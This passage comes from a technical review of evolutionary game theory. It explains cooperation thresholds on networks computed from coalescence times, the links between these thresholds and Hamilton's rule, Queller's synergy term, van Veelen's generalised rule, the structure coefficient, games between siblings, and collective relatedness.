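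Two stars, each with a large number $n$ of leaves, can be joined by linking their hubs. When one hub dies, the other hub competes with the dead hub's leaves to fill the vacant site. If the surviving hub is a cooperator, many of its own leaves are probably its offspring and are helping it. This help can give it an advantage over the dead hub's leaves.

The coalescence times can be approximated by hand. Lines that start at a hub and one of its leaves take about 5 steps to coalesce, and lines that start at two leaves of the same star take about 6. Lines in different stars take about $2n$ steps, because only one of a hub's $n+1$ links leads to the other star. Each step of a walk crosses between the stars with a probability of about $1/(2n)$, so each step adds about $2n \times 1/(2n) = 1$ to the average coalescence time. This gives $t_1 = 5 + 1 = 6$ and $t_3 = 5 + 3 = 8$. A two-step walk without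 a crossing goes from leaf to leaf half the time and returns to its hub otherwise, so $t_2 = 6/2 + 2 = 5$. The threshold is $5/(8-6) = 5/2$.

With one leaf per hub, the joined stars form a path of four nodes, and the threshold is 4. With ten leaves per hub, it is 2.7. If many stars have all their hubs linked, it falls to 3/2. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs also helps, though less. The threshold is then 8 with many leaves and 58 with six, and with four leaves cooperation cannot succeed.

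Cooperation does best where individuals have one close partner. Suppose everyone in a large population has four neighbours and meets one of them $w$ times as often as each of the others. The threshold is then $(w+3)^2/(w^2+3)$, which is 4 when $w = 1$, 3 when $w = 3$ and 1.6 when $w = 10$. Small, nearly isolated groups also favour cooperation. If 100 individuals live in groups with very rare links between them, the threshold is close to 1 for pairs, 3.1 for groups of four, 10.8 for groups of ten and 2,401 for two groups of fifty.

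### Random and real networks

Allen's team applied the formula to 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals, generated by ten different models. Of these, 71% had a positive threshold, so cooperation would succeed on them if the benefit were large enough. Every positive threshold was above the network's average number of neighbours. Cooperation became harder as that average rose, and eventually impossible, but thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average. The number of neighbours each individual has doesn't determine the threshold either, because some networks of six individuals have the same neighbour counts but different thresholds.

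The 71% depends on which models and settings they sampled. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, cite it as the share of "spatial structures" that can favour cooperation, which is too general. Among all possible small networks with equally strong links, the share is lower:

| Individuals | Networks | Positive threshold | Negative | None ($t_3 = t_1$) |
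|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

The one network of four with a positive threshold is the path.

The team also calculated thresholds for real networks, including three large human ones:

| Network | Individuals | Average neighbours | $(b/c)^*$ | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 | 3.5 hours |
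| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 | 25 minutes |
| Co-authors in general relativity | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 23 hours |

These numbers depend on what counts as a link. For Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, linking all animals ever seen together produced networks so dense that they behaved like well-mixed populations. Giving chance associations much less weight than preferred companions produced networks that could favour cooperation. A biologist therefore has to decide which contacts matter for the behaviour being studied before calculating a threshold.

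The formula is exact only for very weak selection, so the team tested it with $\delta = 0.025$ and $c = 1$. At these values, a cooperator loses 2.5% of its reproductive rate, the same loss measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. They used four kinds of network with 100 individuals and 500,000 runs per setting. The fixation probability rose above $1/N$ at a benefit very close to the predicted one. This agreement is encouraging because $N\delta$ was 2.5, which is not small.

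For a population of 100, the method requires 4,950 equations, one for each pair. Without assuming weak selection, one would have to consider all $2^{100}$ arrangements of cooperators and defectors. No efficient method exists for selection of arbitrary strength unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The number of equations still grows quickly, to nearly 14 million for the Framingham network. Wang and colleagues say a laptop runs out of memory at about 1,000 individuals, and that the largest population they know of in the literature has about 5,000. Yet Allen's team solved a network of 2,000, with four neighbours each on average, in two minutes on a 2011 laptop. They used an approximate solver that exploits the fact that most coefficients are zero. The practical limit therefore depends heavily on the software and on how sparse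 the network is.

### How the formula relates to Hamilton's rule

The starting probabilities $\pi_i$ in step 3 are also the reproductive values of the positions. Under death-birth updating, everyone is equally likely to die, but an individual with more neighbours can compete for more vacancies. On the path of four, the reproductive value is 1/6 for each end and 1/3 for each middle position. These are also the chances that a neutral mutant starting there takes over. Under birth-death updating, the order reverses because offspring replace well-connected individuals more often. Reproductive value is then inversely proportional to the number of neighbours.

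Coalescence times can be converted into relatedness. If each replacement has a small probability $u$ of mutation, two individuals are identical by descent with probability $1 - u\tau_{ij}$. Putting this into the earlier formula for relatedness gives

$$r_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\tau_{ij}}{\bar\tau},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average coalescence time for two individuals drawn at random in proportion to reproductive value. For a ring of 11, this gives 0.5 for neighbours and 0.1 at two steps, the same as Grafen's values. Writing $r_n$ for the average relatedness between the ends of an $n$-step walk, cooperation succeeds if

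$$b\,(r_1 - r_3) > c\,(1 - r_2).$$

As on Grafen's ring, the subtracted terms, $r_2$ and $r_3$, are the actor's average relatedness to those who gain or lose places because of the actor's help. The threshold value of $c/b$ is therefore $(r_1 - r_3)/(1 - r_2)$, which accounts for both relatedness and competition.

On the path of four, $r_1$ is 0.003, $r_2$ is 0.40 and $r_3$ is −0.15, so neighbours are hardly more related than random members of the population. Putting $r_1$ and the game's payoffs directly into Hamilton's rule would imply that the benefit has to be 319 times the cost. But the individuals who lose out when a neighbour is helped are less related to the actor than average, so the correct cost-to-benefit ratio is $0.15/0.60 = 1/4$.

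Because the donation game is additive, one can also calculate an inclusive fitness effect for each position, weighting by reproductive value as well as relatedness. On the path, this effect is positive at the ends if $b/c$ is above 8/3, but in the middle only if $b/c$ is above 8. A middle individual helps two neighbours who compete with each other, so its help to one partly cancels its help to the other. At $b/c = 4$, the gains at the ends balance the losses in the middle. Selection would favour an allele that made its carriers help only at the ends if $b/c$ were above 8/3.

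On these networks, the effect of cooperation at $i$ on the fitness of $j$ equals the effect of cooperation at $j$ on the fitness of $i$, so inclusive and direct fitness effects are equal at every position. Allen's team calls this an idiosyncratic property of the model. It may not hold if, for example, individuals play with one set of neighbours and compete with another.

### Other starting arrangements

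Wang and colleagues sort extensions of the method by how much of it each one changes. A new network only requires solving the same equations again. A new payoff function changes which coalescence times one needs, and a new update rule requires deriving the condition from the beginning.

The calculation changes only slightly for a different starting arrangement. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) shows how to calculate the fixation probability from any arrangement of the two types. The neutral benchmark becomes the total reproductive value of the positions where cooperators start. For the donation game, the equations in step 2 still apply, but a step counts only if the two lines are at positions that started with different types.

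On the path of four, a lone cooperator has a threshold of 4 wherever it starts. With two cooperators, the arrangement matters:

| Starting places of the two cooperators | $(b/c)^*$ |
|---|---|
| Side by side at one end (1 and 2) | 2.67 |
| Alternating with defectors (1 and 3) | 4 |
| Both ends (1 and 4), or both middle places (2 and 3) | 13.3 |

Two cooperators at one end help each other from the start and meet defectors at only one boundary. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) points out that if selection does not favour cooperation from the best possible starting arrangement, it cannot favour it from any other.

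### Layered networks and unequal contacts

People often belong to several networks at once. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, model individuals who play the donation game in one network while a new opinion competes with an old one in a second. Payoffs from both networks determine whom others copy. If the new opinion pays $s$ more than the old one, the threshold becomes

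$$\left(\frac bc\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3 - t_1} + \frac{s\,\varphi}{c\,(t_3 - t_1)}.$$

If cooperators are more likely than their competitors to hold the new opinion, $\varphi$ is negative and an advantageous opinion makes cooperation easier. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-dilemmatic social dynamics promote cooperation in multilayer networks* (2026), gives the example of a ring of ten, where the threshold falls from 2.67 to 2.57 when the new opinion has a payoff of 2 and the old one has a payoff of 1.

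The titles overstate the results. Bhaumik and Masuda examined every two-layer network of six individuals with every starting position, about 2.8 million combinations. Cooperation was possible in 17% of them. Among these, an advantageous new opinion lowered the threshold in only about 37% of cases and raised it in the rest. A disadvantageous opinion had the opposite effect.

Birth-death updating never favours cooperation on networks that look the same from every position, but it can on some others whose links differ in strength. Chowdhury (2026), in *The resource cost of cooperative invasion*, studies a path of six individuals whose links have strengths $Q, q, 1, q, Q$, with $Q \gg q \gg 1$. The two individuals in the middle are rarely replaced, because their neighbours send nearly all their offspring elsewhere. Each middle individual keeps replacing its outer neighbour, and eventually its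 whole half of the path has its type. A cooperating half, with a payoff of $b - c$, then competes as a group against a defecting half, with a payoff of zero, so the threshold can come close to 1.

But the links have to be extremely unequal. A threshold of 1.1 requires $q$ to be about 120 and $Q$ about 66,000, by Chowdhury's approximation for small gaps. If mutants arise only in newborns, the strongest link must be about 4 million times as strong as the weakest, because newborns seldom land in the protected positions. Birth-death updating therefore does not rule out cooperation in principle, but few real populations are likely to have contacts this unequal.

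### Social comparison, punishment and changing games

*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* lets an individual's success depend on its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times its neighbours' average payoff. This brings in walks of four steps:

$$\left(\frac bc\right)^* = \frac{t_2 + \lambda(t_3 - t_1)}{(t_3 - t_1) + \lambda(t_4 - t_2)}.$$

On the path of four, $t_4$ is 40/21 and the formula simplifies to $(4+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. The threshold is 3 when $\lambda = 0.5$, where individuals benefit from their neighbours' success, and 7 when $\lambda = -0.5$, where they suffer from it.

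The same study searched for the values of $\lambda$, one per individual, that make cooperation easiest, and brought the threshold below 0.5 on all seven networks it tried. Selection would then favour cooperation even when its cost exceeds its benefit. The average $\lambda$ was between 31 and 237, so neighbours' payoffs counted far more than an individual's own. The study did not calibrate $\lambda$ against behavioural data, and values this large are hard to believe.

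*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (Yu, Sheng and Wang, 2026) adds random punishment of defectors by cooperators, and lets individuals differ in how much weight they give to the risk. This adds further cost and benefit terms to the threshold. On a large star, suppose punishing has no cost, happens half the time, and takes away a defector's whole payoff if all its neighbours cooperate. The threshold is then 6 if the individual at the hub is risk-neutral, and 3 if it is as risk-averse as the model allows. Most of the improvement comes from the punishment, since the star has no threshold without it.

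Zhang and colleagues let the game change between rounds. In one version, when two partners both cooperate, the benefit in their next round is larger by $\Delta b$. With $\Delta b = c$, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.92 for two large joined stars, and from 8 to 5.6 for the star with paired leaves. In a very large population where everyone is linked to everyone else, $\Delta b$ has to exceed $3c$, which is the one-third rule again. Their calculation replaces the changing games with a single fixed one, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

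They also find that a star has a finite threshold if its members sometimes play a snowdrift game, in which both players receive the benefit if at least one cooperates. But in that game, cooperating is better than defecting against a defector if $b > c$, so part of the cooperation is no longer altruistic.

When payoffs are not additive, Zhang and colleagues have to calculate when three ancestral lines meet, not just two, so the number of equations grows with the cube of the population size instead of the square.

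## Two-player games whose payoffs do not add

Two hunters working together may catch more than twice as much as one hunter alone, or less than twice as much. Each of two cooperators then gets $b - c + d$ instead of $b - c$, where the synergy $d$ can be positive or negative. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, effects on survival are more likely to multiply than to add. If cooperating lowers an animal's chance of survival by 10% and raises its partner's by 50%, two cooperators each have $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ times the usual chance. Adding the effects would give 1.4, so $d = -0.05$. If both effects were ten times smaller, $d$ would be a hundred times smaller, so this kind of synergy matters mainly for acts with large effects.

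The critical ratio $(b/c)^*$ applies when $d$ is zero. To allow for a nonzero $d$, one can add a term to Hamilton's rule or, in a finite population under weak selection, summarise the population's structure in a single number, $\sigma$.

### A third term for synergy

David Queller added the term in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985). His rule is

$$rb + sd > c, \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,pq)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

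The product $pq$ is 1 if an individual and its partner both cooperate, and 0 otherwise. Queller called weights like $s$ "coefficients of synergism". Relatedness measures how much more often cooperators receive help than defectors do, and $s$ measures how much more often they receive the synergy. Defectors never receive it, so $s$ is simply the share of cooperators whose partner cooperates:

$$s = r + (1-r)x.$$

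This share is the wrong weight for $b$ but the right one for $d$.

In the guarding game, $b = 2.6$, $c = 1$, $d = -0.4$ and $r = \tfrac12$, so $s = (1+x)/2$. Guarding spreads if

$$1.3 - 0.4 \times \frac{1+x}{2} > 1,$$

which means $x < 0.5$. The cost, benefit and synergy keep the values they have in the game, whereas the fitted cost and benefit in the two-term regression drift as guarding becomes more common. Only $s$ changes, from 0.6 when a fifth of the population guards to 0.9 when four fifths do.

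Suppose a biologist counts offspring when a fifth of the population guards. The average offspring numbers for the four kinds of individual (guarding or not, with a partner that guards or not) are enough to work out $c$, $b$ and $d$. If relatedness stays at one half, these values correctly predict that guarding stops spreading when 50% of the population guards.

Alan Grafen argued against the extra term in a commentary that accompanied Queller's paper, as van Veelen recounts in the reviews published with *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. In 1992 Queller himself published the two-term regression, which most inclusive fitness theorists adopted instead.

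### Van Veelen's general version

*The general version of Hamilton’s rule* returns to Queller's first approach and allows any number of terms. The derivation starts from the Price equation. Choose any regression model of fitness that includes at least a constant and a term proportional to $p$, and let $\hat w$ be the fitness it assigns to each individual. The errors are again uncorrelated with $p$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat w,p)$ are equal, and

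$$\bar w\,\Delta x = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat w,p) + E(w\,\Delta p).$$

Van Veelen calls this the generalised Price equation. In the last term, $\Delta p$ is the difference between a parent's type and its offspring's average type, so the term is zero if offspring always have their parent's type. Now let the model be a sum of terms $\beta_{k,l}\,p^k q^l$. Dividing the covariance by $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ gives the condition for cooperation to increase,

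$$\sum r_{k,l}\,b_{k,l} > c, \qquad r_{k,l} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\,p^k q^l)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

Here $c = -\beta_{1,0}$, each $b_{k,l}$ is the coefficient $\beta_{k,l}$, and the sum covers every term except the constant and the one for $c$. The familiar $r$ is $r_{0,1}$, and Queller's $s$ is $r_{1,1}$. The simplest models give three rules:

| Rule | Model of fitness | Cooperation increases if | Fitted cost in the guarding game as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 |
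|---|---|---|---|
| Non-social | $\alpha - cp$ | $0 > c$ | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Hamilton's | $\alpha - cp + bq$ | $rb > c$ | 1.13 to 1.27 |
| Queller's | $\alpha - cp + bq + d\,pq$ | $rb + sd > c$ | 1 throughout |

Queller's rule becomes Hamilton's when $d = 0$, and the non-social rule when $b = 0$ as well. If individuals either cooperate or don't, the rule needs no further terms, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Higher powers matter when the amount of help varies, or when each animal has two copies of the gene.

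All three rules give the correct direction of selection in any population, including one that plays the guarding game. Defenders of the two-term regression often cite this generality in its favour. Van Veelen replies that the non-social rule is just as general, yet nobody uses it for social behaviour, because its single coefficient mixes the cost of helping with the help received from relatives. By the same reasoning, one should not use a two-term rule where there is synergy, because its coefficients mix synergy with cost and benefit. This argument is strong, and rejecting it would require explaining why leaving out $d$ is better than leaving out $b$.

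He considers a model well chosen if its coefficients stay constant as the make-up of the population changes. He illustrates the problem with two simulated populations of 27,500 parents, in which a trait affects only its carrier and $p$ takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| True expected number of offspring | Slope of the fitted straight line | Fitted curve (without the constant) |
|---|---|---|
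| $1 + p$ | 0.982 | $0.998p - 0.016p^2$ |
| $1 + p^2$ | 0.984 | $0.040p + 0.944p^2$ |

The straight lines have almost the same slope, although the second population has no linear effect. The curves recover both formulas fairly well, so including an unnecessary term does much less harm than omitting a necessary one. If all the parents in the second population had $p$ between 0 and 0.5, the line's slope would fall to about 0.5. By van Veelen's test, this shift shows that the straight-line model is wrong.

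The method also applies to a gene whose carriers do best with one copy of each allele. Suppose animals with one copy of an allele have a fitness of 1.1, and those with no copies or two copies have a fitness of 1. Fitness is then $1 + 0.4p - 0.4p^2$, where $p$ is 0, ½ or 1 for animals with zero, one or two copies. With random mating, $\mathrm{Cov}(p,p^2)/\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is $\tfrac12 + x$, where $x$ is the frequency of the allele. The allele therefore increases if $0.4 > 0.4(\tfrac12 + x)$, which holds until its frequency reaches 50%.

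Applying the test to small trait differences requires care. Wild and West let the regression coefficients in their definition of inclusive fitness depend on the population's average behaviour. This is valid when everyone behaves almost alike, because the coefficients are slopes at one point on a curve and should change as the population moves along it. The slope gives the current direction of selection, but finding the shape of the whole curve requires van Veelen's extra terms.

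### How reviewers received it

In its published assessment, the journal *eLife* called the paper "a landmark contribution", but the three reviewers were more divided. The third dismissed it as an attempt to improve "a result that is already exactly correct". This misses the point, since van Veelen says repeatedly that the two-term rule always gives the right direction. The second reviewer agreed with him about this.

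The first reviewer agreed with the argument but doubted that it was practical. Biologists rarely estimate even the three quantities in Hamilton's rule, and usually test whether relatedness matters by comparing species. In the guarding game, suppose a fifth of the population guards, offspring numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the observations are independent. A biologist would need nearly 900 individuals for $d$ to be twice its standard error, and would still miss the synergy about half the time. Van Veelen replied that biologists can at least use data to estimate the form of the fitness function, whereas they can't test the regression version of Hamilton's rule, because it always holds.

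The second reviewer objected to the word "generalised", because the new equation applies to exactly the same cases as Price's original covariance equation. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name because his regression equation and his version of Hamilton's rule include the older ones as special cases. The reviewer also objected to his talk of a "true" model, because "real populations are not governed by mathematical models". Van Veelen answered that all statistical inference compares processes that could have produced the data, and that if the data can't distinguish between two models, researchers should be equally undecided between the corresponding rules. That is reasonable, but it means a small study will often leave it unclear which version of Hamilton's rule to use.

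In a commentary on the paper, Allen welcomed the method because it describes interactions more realistically. His main example is help that does most good in moderate amounts. Suppose that an individual receiving an amount $q$ of help has $1 + 4q - 4q^2$ offspring, a number that is highest at $q = \tfrac12$. The slope of a fitted straight line, taken as the "benefit", is 2 if the amounts are evenly spread between 0 and ½, zero if they are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and −2 if they are evenly spread between ½ and 1. The curve's coefficients for $q$ and $q^2$, 4 and −4, are the same in all three cases.

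Allen also points out that van Veelen's method, like the two-term regression, does not predict the outcome of selection. This is true for the generation that supplied the data. Constant coefficients can help predict later generations, as in the guarding game, but only with an assumption about who will pair with whom, which the fitness function doesn't supply. Van Veelen makes a similar distinction, reserving the term "dynamically insufficient" for models that leave out future pairings.

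### The structure coefficient

In a finite population, it is often more useful to know which of two strategies wins in the long run than which one increases this generation. Call the strategies A and B, with these payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $R$ | $S$ |
| B | $T$ | $P$ |

Corina Tarnita and colleagues proved that, under weak selection and mild conditions, selection favours A over B when

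$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P.$$

The structure coefficient $\sigma$ depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. When mutations are equally likely to produce either strategy, selection favours A here if A makes up more than half the population on average over the long run. If mutations are rare, this means $\rho_A > \rho_B$ on the networks considered here.

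One number is enough for two reasons. First, under weak selection, the condition is linear in the payoffs, so it has the form $k_1R + k_2S + k_3T + k_4P > 0$. Second, swapping the names of the strategies swaps $R$ with $P$ and $S$ with $T$, and must reverse the result, so $k_4 = -k_1$ and $k_3 = -k_2$. Dividing by $k_2$ gives the theorem, with $\sigma = k_1/k_2$.

Since $\sigma$ is the same for every game, one can find it from a game whose threshold is already known. In the donation game, the condition is $\sigma(b-c) - c > b$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, this becomes

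$$\frac bc > \frac{\sigma+1}{\sigma-1}.$$

Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs and rare mutation, this threshold must equal $t_2/(t_3-t_1)$, where $t_n$ is the average coalescence time between the ends of an $n$-step walk. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 + t_3 - t_1}{t_2 - t_3 + t_1}.$$

For the path of four, this is $(32 + 61 - 53)/(32 - 61 + 53) = 40/24 = 5/3$.

The result is closely related to Queller's rule. Write $r^*$ for the inverse of the critical ratio, $(t_3-t_1)/t_2$. With $R = b-c+d$, $S = -c$, $T = b$ and $P = 0$, the condition becomes

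$$r^*b + \frac{1+r^*}{2}\,d > c.$$

This is Queller's rule for a population in which half the individuals cooperate, with $r^*$ in place of $r$. The frequency is one half because comparing $\rho_C$ with $\rho_D$ gives equal weight to the stages when cooperators are rare and when they are common. Selection therefore favours guarding only if $r^* > \tfrac12$, or equivalently if the critical ratio is below 2. On the path of four, the left side is $0.65 - 0.25 = 0.4$, so selection favours not guarding. It would favour guarding on a network of many large stars with all their hubs linked, where the critical ratio is 3/2.

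Calculating $\sigma$ requires only information about pairs, even though synergy depends on two partners both cooperating and a third individual may be competing with one of them. Pairs are enough because, among three individuals with two possible strategies, either exactly one pair matches or all three pairs do. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore 1 plus twice the probability that all three individuals match, so the probabilities for pairs determine the probability for triples. Without selection the two strategies are interchangeable, so when all three match, they are all cooperators half the time. This argument doesn't work when comparing a lone cooperator with a neutral mutant, because the strategies are not interchangeable when the population starts with one cooperator and the rest defectors. That comparison can require meeting times for three ancestral lines.

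### A stag hunt

In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. Hunting hares is safer, giving 3 if the partner hunts stags and 2 if the partner also hunts hares. In a large well-mixed population, hunting stags gives a higher average payoff only if more than two thirds of the others do it too.

With these payoffs, the theorem says that selection favours stag hunting if $4\sigma > 3 + 2\sigma$, or $\sigma > 1.5$. Under death-birth updating:

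| Population | $\sigma$ | $\sigma R + S$ | $T + \sigma P$ | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four individuals on a path | 1.67 | 6.67 | 6.33 | Stag |
| Four individuals, all linked | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Hare |
| Very large, four neighbours each | 1.67 | 6.67 | 6.33 | Stag |
| Very large, six neighbours each | 1.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | Hare |
| Framingham social network | 1.29 | 5.15 | 5.57 | Hare |
| Very large, well mixed | 1 | 4 | 5 | Hare |

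This game has cost $c = 2$, benefit $b = 1$ and synergy $d = 3$. The benefit is smaller than the cost, so without synergy stag hunting could not succeed even between identical twins. On the path of four, $r^* = \tfrac14$, and the left side of the condition is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac58 \times 3 = 2.125$, just above the cost. Synergy contributes 1.875 of this total. Population structure still matters, because in a large well-mixed population the weight on $d$ is ½ instead of 5/8, and the total is 1.5, which is below the cost.

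### Where one coefficient is not enough

Tarnita and colleagues proved that $\sigma$ exists but gave no general way to calculate it. McAvoy and Wakeley presented a method in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* that works for any mutation rate and any population of fixed size and structure.

The first limitation is that $\sigma$ depends on the mutation rate as well as the network. McAvoy and Wakeley calculated the effect of selection on networks of 50 individuals and found that a higher mutation rate could turn an advantage for cooperators into a disadvantage. Sometimes a small amount of mutation harmed cooperators but further mutation helped them. The formula in $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ applies only when mutation is rare. For games in which the two strategies can coexist for a long time, the mutation rate may have to be extremely low, because the highest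 rate at which fixation probabilities are still a good guide falls exponentially with population size.

The theorem also assumes that the payoffs are the same everywhere in the network. This assumption fails if each cooperator pays a cost $c$ to produce a fixed total benefit $b$, which is divided equally among its neighbours. Suppose a hub has ten neighbours who have no other contacts, with $b = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. If all eleven cooperate, the hub receives 0.9 from each neighbour and pays 1, so it gains 8. Each neighbour receives 0.09 and pays 1, so it loses 0.91. No single set of values for $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ describes both positions, so McAvoy and Wakeley replace $\sigma$ with two coefficients for every pair of positions.

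On a network with a few highly connected hubs, they found that selection could favour such cooperators even with these values, for which the cost of cooperation exceeds its benefit. A cooperator that reaches a hub fills the neighbouring places with its offspring, who all help it. On a random network without such hubs, selection acted against the same behaviour. High mutation rates also removed the advantage, because the offspring of a cooperator on a hub were then less likely to be cooperators.

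With three or more strategies, non-additive payoffs require information about triples again. McAvoy and Wakeley's method also assumes that the network stays fixed, so it doesn't cover populations whose members change their contacts as they play, as people often do.

### Games between full siblings

In the models so far, each individual has one copy of the gene. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, give each animal two copies and have siblings play a game whose payoffs are chances of survival. Parents pair at random and are monogamous, so the pedigree relatedness between siblings is always ½. Helping may be dominant (one copy of the allele is enough), recessive (two copies are needed) or intermediate (animals with one copy help half the time).

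For the donation game, selection favours helping if $b > 2c$ under all three kinds of inheritance, as Hamilton's rule predicts. With synergy, inheritance matters. In terms of $b$, $c$ and $d$, their conditions are:

| Helping is | Rare helpers can spread if | A population of helpers resists defectors if |
|---|---|---|
| Recessive | $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac14 d > c$ | $\tfrac12 b + d > c$ |
| Intermediate | $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac14 d > c$ | $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac54 d > c$ |
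| Dominant | $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 d > c$ | $\tfrac12 b + \tfrac54 d > c$ |

The weight on $d$ in the middle column is the chance that a rare helper's sibling also helps. If helping is dominant, one parent usually carries one copy of the allele, and half the young inherit it and help. If helping is recessive, helpers appear only when both parents carry a copy, and they make up a quarter of the young. With intermediate inheritance, half the young inherit the allele and those that do help half the time, so the chance is again a quarter.

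Garay and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that some of the conditions coincide. The 5/4 in the last column has a similar explanation. When defection is rare and recessive, three quarters of the siblings help in the families where it appears, and half the copies of its allele are in defectors and half in helpers. A copy therefore saves the cost half the time. Both siblings in its pair help only $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ of the time, so it loses the synergy the other 5/8 of the time, and 5/8 divided by 1/2 is 5/4. Intermediate inheritance gives the same fractions because a carrier of one copy defects half the time.

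Dominance can determine whether helping begins to spread. Suppose $c = 1$, $b = 2.3$ and $d = -0.4$. A recessive allele for helping can spread because the left side is 1.05, which exceeds $c$, but a dominant one can't because the left side is only 0.95. Recessive helpers less often duplicate each other's work. If instead $b = 1.8$ and $d = 0.3$, only the dominant allele can spread, because the left side is 1.05 for a dominant allele and 0.975 for a recessive one. Carriers of the dominant allele more often benefit from the synergy.

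The sign of $d$ limits which outcomes inheritance can produce. In every row, the weight on $d$ is larger in the last column than in the middle one, so helpers and defectors can coexist only if $d$ is negative, and each can resist invasion by the other only if $d$ is positive. This explains why Garay and colleagues found no game in which one kind of inheritance led to coexistence and another to two stable outcomes.

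They also emphasise the "welfare of the family", the sum of the two siblings' chances of survival. If this sum is highest when one sibling helps and the other defects, a population of helpers is never stable. But defectors can win even when the sum is highest with two helpers. They could not explain this intuitively, but the donation game shows the reason. Two helpers have the highest total whenever $b > c$, but selection favours helping only if $b > 2c$, because a helper counts its sibling's survival at half the value of its own. Garay and colleagues suggest that the 2 could equally be the number of players. Half-siblings are a counterexample, because their game also has two players but selection favours helping only if $b > 4c$.

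Even in the donation game, an allele that eventually takes over may decline at first. Suppose every animal starts with one copy of each allele, helping is recessive, the baseline chance of survival is 0.2, $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.1$. The frequency of the helping allele falls from 50% to about 46% in the first generation, although $b$ is six times $c$. All families in this generation have the same mixture of young, so siblings are no more alike at this gene than strangers. The regression coefficient $r$ is therefore zero, despite the pedigree value of ½, and helpers reduce their own survival without favouring other carriers. In the next generation the parents differ at this gene, so $r$ is close to ½ and the allele begins to spread.

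## Acts that need several participants

Wolves hunt elk in packs, and army ants link their bodies into bridges that others cross. When a benefit depends on how many individuals take part, pairwise relatedness may not show who receives it.

Consider a large population, half of it cooperators, that lives in groups of four. One random member of each group is in danger, and the other three can save it only if all three cooperate. Suppose the groups form in one of two ways:

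- Half the groups have three cooperators and one defector, and the other half have one cooperator and three defectors.
- An eighth of the groups have only cooperators, an eighth have only defectors, and the rest have two of each.

In both populations, half of a cooperator's companions cooperate and so do half of a defector's, so $r = 0$. But only defectors are ever saved in the first population, and only cooperators in the second.

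### The relatedness of a set

Allen, Khwaja and colleagues, in *Nonlinear social evolution and the emergence of collective action* (2024), define the collective relatedness of a set $S$ of individuals to a target $g$. Let $p_S$ be 1 if every member of $S$ carries the allele and 0 otherwise, and let $p_g$ be the target's type. Then

$$r_{S,g} = \frac{E[\,p_S\,(p_g - x)\,]}{E[\,x(1-x)\,]},$$

where the averages cover all the states a population passes through when mutation is very rare. Collective relatedness is positive if the target is more likely than an average individual to carry the allele when all of $S$ carry it. If $S$ has one member, this is ordinary relatedness between two individuals.

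Without selection, one can calculate it from family trees. Trace the ancestry of a set back to its common ancestor and add up the lengths of all the branches. Call the expected total $\ell_S$. Then

$$r_{S,g} = \frac{\bar\ell_S - \ell_{S\cup g}}{\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\ell_{S\cup g}$ is the length of the tree for the set and its target, $\bar\ell_S$ is the average length with a random individual in place of the target, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length for two random individuals. A target is positively related to the set if it adds less branch length than a random individual would.

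The lengths come from linear equations like those for pairwise coalescence times. *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (2022) extends the pairwise equations to sets of any size. One solves them for pairs first, then for trios, and so on. A population of 100 has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 trios and 3.9 million sets of four.

When two individuals act on a third, pairwise relatedness is still enough, as it is for the structure coefficient $\sigma$, because the pair's relatedness to the target is the average of its two members' relatedness to the target. Sets of four can't be reduced to pairs in this way, so pairwise relatedness is no longer enough once three individuals act on a fourth, as in the rescue example.

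### The condition for selection

The next step is to split each individual's fitness into effects of sets. If one helper gives a target 1 unit and two helpers together give it 5, each helper has an effect of 1 and the pair has a further effect of 3. Let $e_{S,g}$ be the effect on $g$ that appears only when all of $S$ carry the allele, measured in reproductive value. Selection favours the allele, in the sense that $\rho_C > \rho_D$, if

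$$\sum_g \sum_S e_{S,g}\, r_{S,g} > 0.$$

This condition holds at any selection strength, as long as the population's size and structure stay fixed. But strong selection alters the collective relatedness and makes it very hard to calculate. Under weak selection, one can calculate it from the neutral trees, which makes the weak-selection version practical to apply.

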